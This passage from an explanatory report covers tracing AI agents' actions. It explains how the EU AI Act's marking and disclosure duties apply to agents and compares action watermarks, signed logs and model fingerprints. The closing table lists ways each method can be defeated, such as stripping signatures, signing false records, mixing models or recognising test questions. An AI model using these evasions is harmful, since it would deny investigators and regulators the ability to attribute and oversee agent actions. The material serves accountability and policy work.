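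A major advantage of fingerprints is that they don't need the cooperation of the agent's builder. Even if a harmful agent has no watermark and its logs are unsigned, an investigator may be able to identify the underlying model. But if that model is freely available, knowing its name does little to identify the person using it.

### What European law requires companies to mark

The EU's AI Act requires providers to mark "synthetic audio, image, video or text content" in a machine-readable format (European Commission, *Article 50*). This duty does not cover an agent's actions as such, and the text does not mention tool calls or decisions.

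Under guidelines that the European Commission (2026) issued on July 20, if an agent's action produces content that people can see or hear, the provider must mark it. An action that is not meant for people to perceive directly, such as a web request or browser action, is not synthetic content and needs no mark. The guidelines also exclude an agent's reasoning, source code, and messages that only other machines process. In the ticket example, the provider therefore does not have to mark the call that books the seat, but may have to mark an email that the agent writes to the traveller.

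Article 50(1) separately requires providers to ensure that agents interacting with people disclose that they are AI and on whose behalf they are acting. A hidden watermark cannot meet this duty on its own, because people would not notice it. The guidelines suggest verifiable credentials, which are closer to signatures than to watermarks, as one way for an agent to prove its identity. The EU's digital identity wallets include such credentials.

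According to *EU AI Act* (2026), a guide by the law firm Orrick, the 2026 code of practice covers marking and labelling content but not the duty in Article 50(1). The code does not extend the marking duty to actions. Signatories must generally combine signed metadata with a hidden watermark. Plain text cannot carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and only above 200 tokens. Logging and fingerprinting are optional.

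The code is voluntary, and about 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July, according to the European Commission. The law is binding, and its marking duty has applied to new systems since August 2, 2026 and to older ones since December 2, according to the Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Under the Commission's current reading, companies have no legal reason under Article 50(2) to watermark tool calls, but the guidelines are not binding, so a court could interpret the law differently.

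### The three kinds of evidence compared

| | Action watermark | Signed log | Natural fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it identifies | The key or identifier used by the agent, and so possibly one customer | The holder of the signing key, and any later change to a signed record | A model, or a model combined with its framework |
| Whose cooperation it needs | Whoever runs the agent's decision software, and whoever supplies the log | The signer, and everyone who passes on the log with its signatures | For AgentProv, access to the service and a trusted copy of the model; for browser agents, the website and sample sessions from known models |
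| What defeats it | Too few free choices, enough missing or altered steps, or copied decisions if step keys repeat | Removing the signatures, stealing the private key, or signing false records | Mixing models, recognising the test questions, changing the framework, or using an unknown model |
| What it costs the agent | No measured loss of task success if it preserves the action probabilities; about 8 percentage points in the clearest case of a strong bias | No change to its choices, but some computation and storage for every action | Nothing during normal work; an AgentProv audit sends the service 1,000 extra queries |
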